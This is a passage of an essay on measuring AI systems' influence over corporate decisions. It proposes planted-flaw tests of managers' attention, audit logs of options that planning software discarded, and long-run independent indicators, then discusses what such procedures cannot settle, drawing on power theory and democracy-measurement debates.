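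The last row is also ambiguous, because managers may accept most recommendations either because the advice is good or because they no longer check it. The group and its critics could agree on a test before seeing any results. Researchers would plant a serious flaw in the software's advice on 40 past cases and give those cases to managers. If managers caught at least 32 of the flaws, that would count against the claim that human approval is empty. If they caught 16 or fewer, it would count against the claim that people are still in charge. A result in between would count for neither side.

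The test measures attention, but a manager may notice a flaw and still approve the plan because rejecting it would cause a month's delay. So, as Hunter might have done, the group would also ask staff anonymously whose agreement people need before they dare to make a proposal. If staff reply that nothing goes ahead without the planning system's agreement, but the records show that managers overrule it a third of the time, the report should include both findings.

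Researchers now have one advantage over Bachrach and Baratz, because software can log the options it evaluated and dropped before any manager saw them. Some nondecisions therefore leave a record. If the log shows that the system dropped every plan that kept a factory open, somebody can ask why. The log will not contain options the system never generated or proposals an employee did not bother to enter.

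One firm cannot represent an economy, and an AI company would be an especially poor choice because its staff are unusually willing to use AI. The group would need a random sample of firms and would report both the average per firm and the average per employee, since the two averages could move in opposite directions if a few giant employers delegate a great deal to AI.

Companies will resist handing over records of their most sensitive decisions, as Anthropic did when it redacted much of METR's evidence. But national statistical offices already let approved researchers use confidential business data in secure conditions. A trade-union economist and an employers' association economist could study company records under the same rules, each with the right to publish their own interpretation. The company could remove trade secrets if an outside referee approved each removal.

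The group would repeat the exercise every year for at least ten years, with money that neither an AI company nor a single government could withdraw. Each year it would also re-rate the first year's decisions with the current method. If those decisions scored 60 per cent at first and 70 per cent under a new rating model, about ten points of any apparent rise would come from the change of model.

The published report would give only the figures. Shareholders who welcomed a share of 60 per cent and a union that objected to it could both cite the same table.

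### What no procedure can settle

Lukes would not be satisfied with any of this. A manager who has taken a system's advice for ten years may have come to want what it recommends. He could catch every planted flaw and sincerely approve the system's plans, and whether he still has influence would depend on how one defines influence. The planted flaws would not settle this, because the researchers had to decide what counted as a flaw.

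The participants in the backsliding dispute had better data than anyone who studied New Haven, but they still disagreed about what democracy includes. *Objectivity of measurement in political science*, a philosophical article about their exchange, distinguishes the objectivity of researchers, their methods and the thing they measure, and treats the last as the main difficulty. Coders can follow clear rules carefully and still measure something that other people would not call democracy.

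A measure can also avoid controversy by leaving the contested question unanswered. One critic of Little and Meng's index noticed that it scored Afghanistan above Canada. Little and Meng replied that some countries lacked data for parts of the index, that it was meant only to track change over time, and that the size of a score meant nothing by itself. That was a fair defence for their purpose, but people cannot use the index to find out whether they live in a democracy.

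An indicator of AI's influence could go the same way. A group that wanted to offend nobody might count every automated decision equally, however trivial. People could easily agree on that number, but few would have a reason to look it up. For the indicator to be useful, somebody has to decide which decisions matter, and workers who would lose their jobs if a factory closed will not always agree with its owners about that.
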